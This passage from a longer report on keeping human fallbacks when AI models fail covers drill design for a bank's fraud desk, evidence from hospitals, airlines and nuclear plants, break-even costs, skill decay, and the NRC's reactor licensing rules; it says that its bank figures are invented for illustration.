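confident after one test or none ≥ 93% + (47% + 26%) − 100% = 66%

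At least two-thirds of the executives were therefore basing their confidence on one test at most, and a "scenario test" could be anything from an hour's discussion to a live switch-off.

Firms also rehearse together. UK authorities and firms hold a sector-wide simulation called SIMEX every two years. The US securities industry's 2023 exercise, Quantum Dawn VII, simulated the loss of a critical outside supplier, which is similar to losing an AI developer. Such exercises mainly test how firms share information and coordinate decisions.

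The Bank of England's recent work on AI addresses other dangers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of AI-driven shocks (Gerace's *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say* (2026)). The Bank replied that it was already running simulations focused on "herding", in which many market participants act alike (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). It has also planned a war game about job losses and loan defaults, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026). The current exercise in the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* series is about private markets.

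No sector-wide exercise is known to have simulated the loss of an AI model, or a model that stays on and makes mistakes. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it also warned that the risk could rise quickly (Bruce, 2026).

### A drill for the fraud desk

If the imaginary bank loses its fraud model, it plans to release 2,400 of its 4,000 daily alerts by fixed rules and have forty analysts check the other 1,600. It could test this plan on a tenth of the alerts for three days. The rules would release 240 alerts a day, and four analysts would check the other 160. Each analyst would have 40 a day, as in a real failure, but fewer customers would be exposed than in a full-scale drill. The bank would need to test separately whether it could assemble forty analysts, perhaps by phoning everyone on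 its call-out list one evening and counting how many could come in.

During the drill, the model keeps scoring alerts as a safeguard, but analysts can't see the scores. If an analyst releases a payment that the model scored as highly suspicious, a second investigator checks it before the money moves, but the results still record the analyst's own decision. A controller stops the drill if any payment has waited 20 hours, four hours short of the bank's limit, or if a real incident begins. Everyone learns a phrase that means "this is not part of the drill".

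Staff know that the drill will happen sometime that quarter, but only the controller, the head of the desk and one engineer know the date. The controller draws the team by lot from the whole rota. At 10:40 on a busy weekday, the scores stop arriving. A bank that has never run such a drill should announce its first one, because people who are still learning a procedure gain little from being surprised.

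Live alerts are a poor test of whether analysts can catch fraud, because only about 2% of the bank's alerts are fraud, which is eight a day in this sample. Even if all eight reached the analysts, someone who released every payment unread would be right 95% of the time. The controller replaces ten ordinary alerts a day with old frauds disguised as new ones, and colleagues outside the drill handle the ten removed alerts.

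These results are invented:

| Measure | How the bank counts it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first missing score to the first report | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time to first correct case | From the first missing score to the first correct decision without it | 6 hours | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Throughput | Alerts decided per analyst per day | 40 | 38 on day two, 31 on day three |
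| Error rate, frauds | Planted frauds that analysts release | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 on day two, 3 in 10 on day three |
| Error rate, genuine payments | Genuine payments that analysts block | 5% | 4% on day two, 5% on day three |

Throughput averaged 34.5 alerts over the two full days, which suggests the bank needs 47 analysts rather than 40. At the third day's pace it would need 52, and the pace may still be falling. With only ten planted frauds a day, the rise in missed frauds could easily be chance, so the bank should plant more next time.

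In the review, the team traces each missed target to a cause and gives one person a deadline for fixing it. Suppose the first correct case came late because only one engineer had permission to switch on the fixed rules, and she was at lunch and then in a meeting. The bank gives two of her colleagues the same permission. A month later it retests only that step, without her, and closes the finding only if one of the colleagues switches on the rules in time.

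### When the model stays on but gives wrong answers

*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) shows how people may react to a plausible false display. In a German hospital's training ward, the researchers asked 20 intensive care nurses to each look after three patients played by actors, and told them the study was about improving workflows. One after another, the three patients' monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure, then all six monitors on the ward did. The patients said they felt fine.

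None of the 20 nurses rejected the readings during the first three false alarms, which took about four minutes in all. Twelve rejected them after all six monitors had raised the alarm. Of the other eight, four were unsure and stopped acting, and four continued treatment that would have harmed real patients. The nurses who recognised the fault talked more with the patients and used simple checks more, such as measuring blood pressure by hand.

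The monitors were not learned models, and a colleague who knew about the experiment gave the nurses hints, so the 60% success rate is a poor guide to how staff would do in other workplaces. But the experiment is good evidence that trained staff can act on a false reading even when the condition of the patient in front of them contradicts it.

Fraud analysts have less information than those nurses, because they never see the payments the model releases. If the model starts treating payments to newly opened accounts as safe, analysts notice at most a slightly shorter queue. The drill therefore has to test the bank's independent check, in which someone resubmits 200 old alerts each morning and investigates if more than six decisions have changed.

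The controller secretly alters 12 of the 200 results but leaves the model's real decisions unchanged, so no customer is at risk. Timing starts from the imagined beginning of the fault, say 10:00 the previous day. If the check runs at 08:00, the fault has lasted 22 hours, and the model would have released about 3,100 payments in that time.

Suppose the checker reports the problem at 08:20 but has to wait until 11:20 for a manager who can stop the automatic releases. The delay lets through another 425 payments. Giving the checker authority to stop the model would help more than training them to check more carefully. The bank should also measure how many payments released since 10:00 the previous day it can find and recheck. On other mornings, the controller should alter only three results, to see whether staff stop a model that is within its limit.

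A partial failure can also confuse people. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (*39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, 2019) describe an eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit, where staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault because the network loss was patchy. The bank could simulate this by sending scores to only some analysts.

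### How drills mislead

A drill can go perfectly because the people taking part were unusually well prepared. In July 2024, 60 staff at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea simulated a failure of the hospital's records and ordering systems. They completed all seven patient cases, with every bill correct. Bae and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their virtual hospital works as a training tool, but it is weak evidence that the hospital is ready for a real failure. The same 60 people had taken part the year before and had training sessions before this exercise. They sat together in one room with a working network and handled seven patients, while the hospital normally sees about 3,500 outpatients a day.

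Planned shutdowns also make the fallback look better than it is. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes one that ran from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning, on a date staff knew in advance. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions, and each took almost 19 minutes on average to carry out. A shutdown at that hour is sensible for an upgrade, but it doesn't show how long the queue would be at eleven in the morning.

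Short drills end before the worst part of a long outage. After ransomware attacks in California, emergency visits at the affected hospitals fell by about 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, according to Physician's Weekly (2024). Staff wouldn't see the effects of a second week in a three-hour exercise, or in the two hours that NERC requires on a backup control centre. Most organisations can't switch a system off for two weeks, but they can start a drill with a backlog and a team at the end of its shift.

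Finally, finding a problem in a drill doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it. ONC advises hospitals to keep a log of all downtime tests, which makes repeated failures easy to spot. If staff could not log in to the read-only copy in March, for example, the September drill should start with that login, on a different ward.

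## What readiness costs and why it lapses

An organisation that keeps a manual fallback has to pay for training, simulators, spare staff and a second set of tools. Drills take staff away from their ordinary work. When staff practise on live work, it slows down, and if the model does the job better than they do, customers or patients also get worse results. The spending and disruption recur every year, but the failure that the fallback is meant for may never happen.

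### What airlines and nuclear plants pay

US airlines had until 2019 to add hand-flown exercises to their simulator training. According to the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the exercises add 30 to 45 minutes to each refresher session. A simulator rents for $500 an hour, so the added time costs at most $375 per session, plus the cost of an instructor. Airlines objected that they book simulators in four-hour blocks, so a session that overran could cost them another $2,000. The FAA answered that airlines did not have to use those blocks and had five years to rearrange their sessions.

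Simulator rental makes up a fairly small part of the rule's cost. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $323.1 million over ten years if simulators rented for $550 an hour, and $332.4 million at $600. The $9.3 million difference implies 186,000 hours of simulator time. At $500 an hour, that time would cost $93 million, about 30% of a total of roughly $314 million. Most of the rest is presumably the time of pilots and instructors.

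Nuclear plants also pay mainly for people. Reactor operators spend one week in training for every five weeks of work, according to Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* (2021), so a plant that needs five crews on duty has to employ six. New operators train for 18 months before getting a licence. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reports that yearly turnover among plant operators rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 7.0% in 2022. A plant with 60 licensed operators would need about six trainees at any time to replace those leaving at the higher rate, compared with about four at the lower rate.

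### The break-even test

Readiness pays for itself when:

yearly cost + yearly harm from practice < yearly chance of failure × loss that the fallback prevents

Suppose the imaginary bank keeps forty people able to sort fraud alerts without the model. Half of them normally work in other departments, so the bank pays only for their practice days:

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five practice days each for 40 people | €80,000 |
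| Simulator and its upkeep | €60,000 |
| Fixed rules and separate access to payments | €30,000 |
| Slower live work during practice | €20,000 |
| Extra frauds missed during practice | €10,000 |
| Total | €200,000 |

If losing the model would cost €5 million without this team and €1 million with it, the team prevents a loss of €4 million:

break-even chance = €200,000 ÷ €4,000,000 = 5% a year

The team is therefore worth its cost if the bank expects to lose the model more often than once in 20 years. This assumes the team always succeeds. If it succeeded only 58% of the time, it would prevent €2.3 million in losses on average, and the break-even chance would rise to 8.6% a year.

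The bank will have trouble finding out whether its yearly chance of a failure is above or below 5%. Ten years without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 26%. To rule out a chance of 5%, the bank would need 59 years without a failure, and it would have replaced its model many times by then.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Suppose each failure has a 90% chance of costing the bank €2 million more without the team, and a 10% chance of costing €22 million more. The average is still €4 million, but there is a 59% chance that the bank's first five failures include none of the €22 million ones. The bank would then estimate from its records that the loss is €2 million and the break-even chance is 10%, twice the true figure.

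The calculation also changes if the bank's other departments use the same model, because it would fail for all of them at once. The twenty people the bank planned to borrow may then be needed in their own departments. In that case, the fallback would prevent a smaller share of the loss when the loss is largest.

The FAA made a similar calculation with real accidents. It found 11 between 1988 and 2009 that the new pilot training might have prevented or made less serious. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* gives the estimates as up to $354 million in costs and $689 million in benefits. The benefit estimate is uncertain because 11 accidents are few enough for chance to matter. The 95% range for the expected number in such a period is about 5.5 to 20. At 5.5, if every accident counted equally, the benefits would be $344 million, slightly less than the highest cost.

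The same kind of test can also go clearly against a safety measure. FAA (2014) explains that the agency left cargo airlines out of its rule on pilots' rest because including them would have cost about $452 million and brought benefits of $3 million to $10 million.

### When practice harms patients

When AI improves the work, having people practice without it can lead to worse results, such as missed cancers in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, AI chose which scans needed two radiologists and which needed one, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers,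 compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

Suppose a screening programme has radiologists read 10,000 scans a year without AI to keep in practice, and 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer:

extra cancers missed = 10,000 × 0.005 × (0.805 − 0.738) = 3.35

About three more women a year would leave screening with a cancer that AI support would have caught. Because of chance variation in the trial, the true figure could be from less than one to about six.

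Those three women would not all suffer the same harm. In the trial covered by ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Over the next two years, 82 more cancers came to light between screenings in the AI group and 93 more in the group screened without AI. Per 10,000 women, screening without AI found 14 fewer cancers, but only two more emerged before the next screening, and that difference could be due to chance. Many of the other missed cancers may grow slowly enough for the next screening to catch them.

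The harm can still outweigh the benefit. If the programme screens 100,000 women a year and loses its AI for three months, it will screen 25,000 women during the outage, 125 of them with cancer. If lack of practice would lower radiologists' detection by ten percentage points, practice would prevent 12 or 13 missed cancers. But practice itself causes 3.35 missed cancers a year, so it breaks even only if such an outage happens about every four years. Live practice without any AI check is hard to justify on those figures, and the programme should look for another way to practise.

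One way is for radiologists to read first and see the AI's result afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the same trial also tested AI in place of one of the two radiologists:

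| Who reads the scan | Unaided practice | Readings by radiologists, compared with two per scan | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two radiologists with AI support (Gommers and colleagues) | None | 44% fewer | 29% more |
| One radiologist, with AI as a separate second reader | Every scan | Half as many | About the same |
| Two radiologists, with AI as a third reader | Every scan | The same | More |

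The trials differed in patients and methods, so the last column can't be used to rank the three arrangements. But the second arrangement gives radiologists constant practice, saves about as much reading as the first, and finds about as many cancers as two radiologists working without AI. Its weakness is that radiologists may search less carefully when they know AI will check their work, so a programme would still need to test them occasionally without that reassurance.

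Practising on old scans with known outcomes harms nobody, and the programme can include many more cancers. A radiologist reading 200 ordinary scans would see about one cancer, but a practice set of 200 could contain 40. But people may learn to see cancer too readily. In one reader experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists working without AI correctly cleared only 77% of the healthy scans, compared with 98.5% in the Swedish trial, though harder cases probably explain part of the gap. Practice sets should therefore include some long runs of normal scans.

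### Why organisations let readiness lapse

Managers can measure the money saved by cutting training more easily than the losses that training prevents. *Process for Significant Nuclear Work Function Innovation Based on Integrated Operations Concepts* (Remer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) lists ways for US nuclear plants to cut labour costs. One proposal would remove eight operations trainers and save $1.0 million, and another would remove 22 posts, mostly for experts whom plants seldom need, and save $3.5 million. Self-service simulations and remote specialists would replace them, which might work well. But each entry lists the posts and dollars saved without estimating how an emergency response might change.

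When failures are rare, practicing for them looks wasteful. When the FAA proposed its pilot training, several airlines said that accident rates had fallen dramatically over 20 years and that the agency should count only the last ten years of accidents. The FAA tried this, and the estimated benefits rose by about 17%. Flying had become safer overall, but the yearly losses that this training might prevent had not fallen. The NRC argued similarly to the airlines, citing better plant performance as a reason to inspect less.

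Staffing also tends to fall to the level that the automated service needs, as NATS found when it had to enter flight plans by hand. The same could happen in breast screening. If AI cuts reading by 44%, a programme that needed 100 hours of reading needs 56. If it kept only enough radiologists for those 56 hours and then lost the AI, it would immediately need 79% more reading time. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries already have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading, so their programmes have good reason to use the saved time instead of holding it in reserve.

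Competition adds to the pressure to cut readiness. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC made US plants buy portable pumps and generators and set up regional centres with more emergency equipment. Remer and colleagues count this spending among the reasons nuclear plants struggle against cheap natural gas and subsidised renewable energy. Gas plants don't need the equipment because they have no reactor to cool, so the difference in cost partly reflects a difference in risk. Two banks with the same fraud model face the same risk, but the one that disbands its manual team saves €200,000 a year and looks no different to customers until the model fails.

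Much of the loss may also fall on other people. If the bank would bear only €1 million of the €4 million loss that its team prevents, the break-even chance for the bank rises from 5% to 20%. At a true chance of 10%, the team is worth having for society but not for the bank. The Bank of England's *Cost benefit analysis* (2023) makes the related point that a single firm cannot manage the risk that arises when many others independently choose the same supplier.

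### Binding minimums

A legal minimum prevents competitors from saving money by dropping their fallback. The FAA refused to exempt small airlines from its training rule, although it expected the cost to exceed 1% of yearly revenue at two of the 22 it examined. Small airlines had had the same kind of accident, and the agency wanted one safety standard for all airlines.

A minimum number of training hours is easy to check but can waste time. In 2016, the US nuclear industry dropped its self-imposed minimum for experienced staff other than licensed operators. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Non-Licensed Operator/Maintenance and Technical Continuing Training* argues that this lets plants concentrate on the quality of training. Dropping the minimum is sensible if plants test what people can do. Without such a test, a plant could cut useful training along with wasteful training, and nobody outside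 the plant would notice.

Regulators also have to enforce a rule before the failure. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* describes how PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, inspected the fuel company Colonial in 2020 and concluded that it had probably failed to prepare adequately for shutting down and restarting its pipeline by hand. PHMSA told the company soon afterwards. Ransomware hit Colonial in May 2021, and PHMSA proposed a $986,400 penalty a year later for alleged violations that included the inadequate preparation.

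*PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, objects that forcing a company to run a pipeline by hand may not make it safer, and that the company may prefer to assess the situation first. This is a good argument against ordering manual operation during an incident, but a weak one against preparing for it, because a company that hasn't prepared can't choose to operate manually.

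### Insurance, disclosure, shared teams and liability

Insurers could charge a bank less if it shows recent drill results. Managers would then see part of the avoided loss as a saving in this year's budget. But insurers would struggle to estimate the chance of a rare failure, and if hundreds of clients used the same model, they might all claim in the same week. An insurer could respond by excluding that kind of failure, which worries regulators most.

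Disclosure would help customers and investors tell a prepared bank from an unprepared one. According to The Stack, UK financial firms must report operational incidents and important suppliers to their regulators from 18 March 2027. Those reports will show which firms depend on a supplier, but not whether staff can work without it. Publishing drill results would be more useful, provided every firm ran the same scenario, because a firm that designs its own drill can choose an easy one. Firms would also have to collect the data first, which most airlines in the 2016 audit of pilot training had not done.

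Sharing a reserve team spreads its cost. The US nuclear industry already shares equipment this way, through regional centres that can send it to any plant in the country by lorry or helicopter. Suppose fifty banks share a team of twenty trained analysts, enough to cover one bank, and each bank has a 5% chance a year of losing its model for ten days. If the failures are unrelated, two or three banks would call on the team in an average year, and seldom at the same time. If all fifty use the same model and it fails, they would need 1,000 analysts on the same day. Sharing also works better for equipment than for judgement, because a pump fits any plant with the right connector, while an analyst has to know the bank's customers.

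Making suppliers pay for the losses they cause would give them a reason to announce changes early and keep older versions running. It could also lead the bank to prepare less, since compensation would cover the losses that a manual team prevents. A liability rule could avoid this by covering only what a prepared bank would still have lost, which is €1 million of the €5 million in the example. Liability would do little when a government orders the supplier to stop, as in June 2026.

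The UK has instead chosen to supervise critical suppliers directly. The Bank of England expected this to cost each supplier £660,000 to £930,000 at first and about £500,000 a year afterwards. For twenty suppliers, it estimated a net benefit of £5 million to £62 million a year. The range is wide partly because major failures are rare, and only 12 suppliers had given usable cost figures in its survey.

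### Whether mandates only produce paperwork

Critics of binding rules say that organisations respond by writing documents, and the paperwork is substantial. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork* reports an official estimate that the rules on operators' licences require 171,299 hours of paperwork a year from 94 respondents. That is about 1,800 hours each, or roughly one full-time job.

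Those rules also require operators to take tests they can fail. The NRC has expected the two-yearly review to involve a week at the plant and an examiner qualified on that manufacturer's type of reactor. An organisation that can satisfy a mandate without switching anything off is much more likely to produce only paperwork. A banking regulator could avoid this by asking how many alerts a randomly chosen team cleared without the model, and by sending someone to watch.

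Inspections are expensive, so the regulator might visit only one bank in ten each year. A bank that saves €200,000 by letting its team's readiness lapse would then gain on average unless the fine exceeded €2 million, about twice what PHMSA proposed for Colonial. Visiting one bank in four would lower that threshold to €800,000 but require two and a half times as many visits.

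## Keeping a fallback when few people have the skill

Refresher training is meant for people who once learned to do the work. An airline pilot who has relied on the autopilot for a year has landed by hand many times before, and practice can bring much of that skill back. A fraud analyst hired after the bank introduced its model may never have sorted alerts without it, and would then need full training, which takes much longer. US reactor operators, for example, need 18 months to qualify.

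The skill base is everyone who can do a function unaided to the required standard. As these people retire or change jobs, the organisation also loses its instructors and examiners. An examiner who has never done the work unaided can compare answers with a written key, but will have trouble judging an unusual case the key doesn't cover.

### How fast the skill base shrinks

Suppose 1,000 people can do a job unaided when a model takes it over. Each year 6% of them leave, and their replacements learn only to work with the model:

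people left after t years = 1,000 × 0.94ᵗ

| Years since the model took over | People who can work unaided |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 734 |
| 10 | 539 |
| 14 | 421 |
| 15 | 395 |
| 20 | 290 |

If the fallback needs 400 skilled people, it fails in the fifteenth year. Managers may not notice, because the total number of staff stays the same and the model still does the work. The yearly losses don't look alarming either, since they fall from 60 skilled people in the first year to 34 in the tenth.

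The formula is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that people leave at a steady rate, but those with the most unaided experience are often the oldest, and many may retire within a few years of each other. It also counts everyone who once had the skill as still having it. If a quarter of them would now fail a test for lack of practice, the number who can do the job falls below 400 in the eleventh year.

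### Why recovery is slower than decline

Suppose the organisation now decides to rebuild its skilled staff. It can spare one skilled person in ten to teach, each instructor takes one new trainee a year, and training lasts two years. Every trainee finishes, and 6% of the skilled staff still leave each year.

| When rebuilding starts | Skilled people at that point | Years needed to get back to 1,000 |
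|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 734 | 12 |
| After 10 years | 539 | 20 |
| After 15 years | 395 | 29 |

An organisation that waits 15 years before rebuilding needs almost twice as long to recover as it took to decline. In the first year of rebuilding, the number of skilled people falls further, to 372, because no trainees have finished yet. After that it grows by less than 4% a year, because few skilled people are available to teach and most of those they train only replace people who leave.

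If only six in every hundred skilled people could teach, new trainees would exactly replace the people who leave. With fewer teachers, the number of skilled people would keep shrinking, and the organisation would have to find teachers elsewhere.

If each instructor took two new trainees a year instead of one, the 29 years would fall to ten. But class size is limited because an instructor can watch only a few trainees handle difficult cases, even if they can lecture to fifty. Trainees also need real or realistic work to practise on, and the model now does most of the real work.

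### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation to its fleet in 2006 because satellite navigation is far more accurate and takes no effort. Celestial navigation means working out a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun, moon and stars above the horizon with a sextant. As Tim Prudente reported in the Annapolis newspaper *The Capital* in 2015, the Navy resumed this training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy reinstated the subject in 2015. The academy was concerned that ships had no backup if an attacker disabled satellite navigation or the computers that use it.

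The Navy still had much of what it needed to resume teaching celestial navigation. Fleet training had stopped for only five years, so many serving officers had learned the method before it stopped. The US Naval Observatory still published the yearly tables of star positions that navigators need. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, because its graduates must pass a Coast Guard licensing exam that includes it. That requirement had kept a supply of teachers in the country while the Navy had no immediate use for them.

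Restoring the course does not by itself prove that the Navy has regained the skill. The academy began with an introduction to the subject, and a midshipman who has attended a few lessons may still be unable to fix a ship's position in bad weather. To know whether the fallback works, the Navy would have to measure how accurately ordinary crews navigate with the satellite receiver off.

### Manual production at Norsk Hydro

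On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Within hours, its plants around the world had to rely on manual skills and paper. A week later, the company said its extrusion business, which pushes heated aluminium through shaped openings to make long sections, was running at 70–80% of normal output, except for a unit that makes building products, which had almost stopped.

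Joe Tidy reported for the BBC in June 2019 that long-retired workers came back to help at some plants after the attack. He didn't say how many returned or how much of the output depended on them, so his report doesn't support the frequent claim that they rescued production. Most of the people running the plants were current employees, and those who had worked there longest were the most likely to remember how to run them without computers.

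Norsk Hydro's staff could also still work the machines by hand. The attack had taken away orders, schedules and other information, but aluminium still behaved the same way when heated, so veterans could use knowledge that was decades old. Similarly, a navigator can use an old textbook because astronomers can predict the positions of the stars.

Many jobs now done by learned models are not this stable. Someone who investigated payment fraud ten years ago knows how to question a customer and follow money between accounts, but may not recognise this year's scams. A bank that plans to call back retired analysts should give them recent cases every few months and keep their system access and contracts ready. Even then, the plan works only while those people are willing and able to return.

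Both organisations lost conventional technology, so their recoveries are weak evidence of how a learned model fails. But they show that an organisation can restore a fallback quickly when equipment, written knowledge and experienced people are all still available.

### Five ways to keep a fallback

| Option | What it can cover | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work for all trainees | Basic skill for everyone, and a supply of future instructors | Skill decay later in their careers |
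| Small expert reserve | Difficult cases, teaching and checks on the model | A large volume of work, or failures in many places at once |
| Rotation through unaided work | Recent practice for many people | Rare emergencies that don't occur during the rotation |
| Second, independent automatic system | Failures within seconds, and a large volume of work | Faults that both systems share, and situations that neither can handle |
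| Safe stop | Failures at any hour, with no expert present | Services that must continue, and the restart |

Making all trainees work without the model keeps the skill from declining. An organisation that keeps 1,000 staff and loses 6% a year hires 60 people annually. If each spends the first six months without the model, about 30 are training at any time. With two trainees to an instructor, the organisation needs 15 instructors. It can easily find them in the first years, but perhaps not in the twentieth.

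A reserve is much cheaper, but only a few of its members are on duty at any time. Twenty experts split into five crews for round-the-clock cover provide four people per shift. Each resignation removes 5% of the experts, and two could leave nobody who understands a particular kind of case. Members will also lose their skill unless they regularly work unaided. Their time is best spent teaching and handling the few cases that less experienced colleagues can't.

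Rotation keeps more people in practice. Suppose everyone works without the model for one month a year and gets half as much done in that month:

lost output = 1/12 × 1/2 ≈ 4%

Rotation works well for people who learned the job unaided as trainees. Those who didn't will need supervision for much longer than a month.

A second automatic system does not require people who can do the work by hand, but someone may have to decide which system to trust when the two disagree. Designers can avoid this by always choosing the more cautious answer, such as holding a payment that either system flags as suspicious, but someone still has to review the held payments. The second system also needs its own maintainers, so the fallback then depends on a different scarce skill.

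A safe stop is the only option in the table that doesn't need a skilled person at the moment of failure. The designers need the expertise instead, because they have to prove in advance that stopping is safe. New US rules apply this idea to nuclear reactors, where a safe stop is difficult because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

### Reactors that don't rely on their operators

The NRC's Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026). It divides plants into two classes. In a self-reliant-mitigation facility, the design keeps the public safe in an accident without depending on operators' actions. Every other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, and its operators need individual licences much like those held by operators at existing reactors.

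In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained that whether a plant belongs in the self-reliant class depends on whether safe operation relies on the operator, however autonomous the plant may be. One commenter wanted "digital software/controls" added to the features that could qualify a plant. The agency refused because it wanted highly robust protection against human error, such as inherent design features or specially engineered safeguards. By that reasoning, a company could not qualify by replacing its operators with a learned model, because it would need a reactor that stays safe even if the operators make mistakes.

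People still have a role at these plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) requires enough staff to monitor a fuelled reactor continually, and operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. They must also receive data from the reactor and be able to send out maintenance staff promptly. An engineer must be available to help with situations not covered by procedures and training.

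Operators at a self-reliant plant work under a general licence, which covers anyone who meets its conditions, so they do not apply to the NRC individually. The plant trains and examines them under programmes the NRC has approved, and reports their names once a year. eCFR's *§ 53.820 Cessation of individual applicability* (2026) ends the licence for anyone who no longer has a job that may involve working the controls.

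The NRC rejected requests to loosen these conditions further. One commenter argued that the simulator requirements were too burdensome for operators with no safety functions, but the agency said it still needed periodic examinations to verify that operators had the necessary knowledge. A New York State energy agency, by contrast, opposed the general licence and wanted medical checks like those for other reactor operators. The NRC replied that these operators would have minimal effect on safety, which justified less oversight.

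The agency also had commercial reasons for the new framework. Its officials told Nuclear News (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026) that they expected to approve designs in 18 months or less and that the application could cost half as much or less. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the older rules dated from a time when engineers knew less about the technology and had weaker tools for analysing its safety.

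### Remote and autonomous microreactors

Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026, would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify under the two entry conditions in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), each reactor would have to contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and a severe accident would have to expose a person outside the controlled area to a total radiation dose of no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts).

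The design would also need two physical protections so that the reactor could stop safely without an expert. Its power would have to fall naturally as it heated up, and it would have to remove leftover heat by highly reliable passive means, which keep working if the main cooling system or the electricity fails. If operators played no part in keeping the dose under the limit, the plant would count as operator-independent and could use general licences. Otherwise it would need individually licensed operators who had passed medical examinations and tests approved by the NRC.

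NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants plan to operate a reactor from outside the site or have it run autonomously. The agency justifies the lighter rules by citing the reactors' simple designs, small amounts of fuel and low potential for radioactive releases. It also wants companies to be able to get licences for many identical reactors quickly. In a press release, the NRC says it expects the rule to save the agency and industry $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion, and that permits and licences could take 6 to 12 months.

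In its proposal, the NRC (2026) expects some operators to have almost no practice, noting that very long periods may pass between occasions when anyone has to work the reactor controls by hand. A general licence would remain valid throughout. Each plant would set up its own programme for keeping operators proficient. It would not have to use a full plant simulator, or hold the separate yearly operating test and written examination every two years that are required at existing reactors.

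Yet these operators would have authority to depart from the licence conditions in an emergency if public safety required it, because the NRC says it "cannot predict every possible scenario". The proposal therefore relies on operators only in accidents that designers have not foreseen. Bainbridge's argument about leaving people only the hard cases applies strongly here, because these operators may never have handled even a routine case. The arrangement is still reasonable if the physical protections hold, since the plant is then safe even without the operator's judgement.

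### The states' objections

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia doubt that the NRC can be so sure about the designs. In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they support new ways of licensing reactors but describe many microreactor designs as "largely untested and experimental". They object that applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality-assurance programmes, which would leave states with few fixed benchmarks for judging a plant's safety. They argue that the agency should slow down and apply more conservative standards if it doesn't yet know enough to write detailed safety criteria for each kind of reactor.

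They also point out that if a mistake led a reactor to release radiation, the states' own residents and workers would be the first to respond. A design that needs no expert in its control room could therefore still need trained people outside it. The proposal would require an emergency plan coordinated with local responders, but it would not define an emergency planning zone around the plant, because the NRC considers the possible doses too low to need one.

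The attorneys general are right that passive safety needs strong evidence, particularly for a first-of-a-kind plant. A company can retrain a poorly trained crew, but a design error repeated in fifty identical reactors is a common-cause failure that training may not fix. The NRC responds that applicants must still support each safety feature with analysis, tests, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. That leaves open how much testing the agency will consider enough. An applicant that relies mainly on calculation deserves much more scrutiny than one with years of measurements from a working reactor.

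The rule still appeared to be a proposal in early December 2026, though Dickson and colleagues had estimated that the final version would be published on 1 December. In October, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) described a different measure, on using government test data, as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the same presidential order. Companies can already apply under Part 53, but they can't yet rely on the terms of Part 57.

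### Whether human fallback will become a fiction

For some functions, the case against relying on people is strong even if an organisation trains them well. A model may do work that nobody has ever done by hand, such as adjusting thousands of connected machines every second, so there are no retired experts to bring back and no instructors to teach it. As models improve, practising without them also means more mistakes and lost output compared with using them, which makes it harder for a fallback to pass the break-even test. The organisation has a strong incentive to keep "staff will take over" in its plan even as the number of people who could do so falls towards zero.

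A fallback plan that relies on people who lack the skill to take over can be worse than no plan. Managers who believe in the human fallback may not pay for an independent backup or a safe stop, and a regulator may approve a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the model fails, staff with the title and authority to take over may make things worse.

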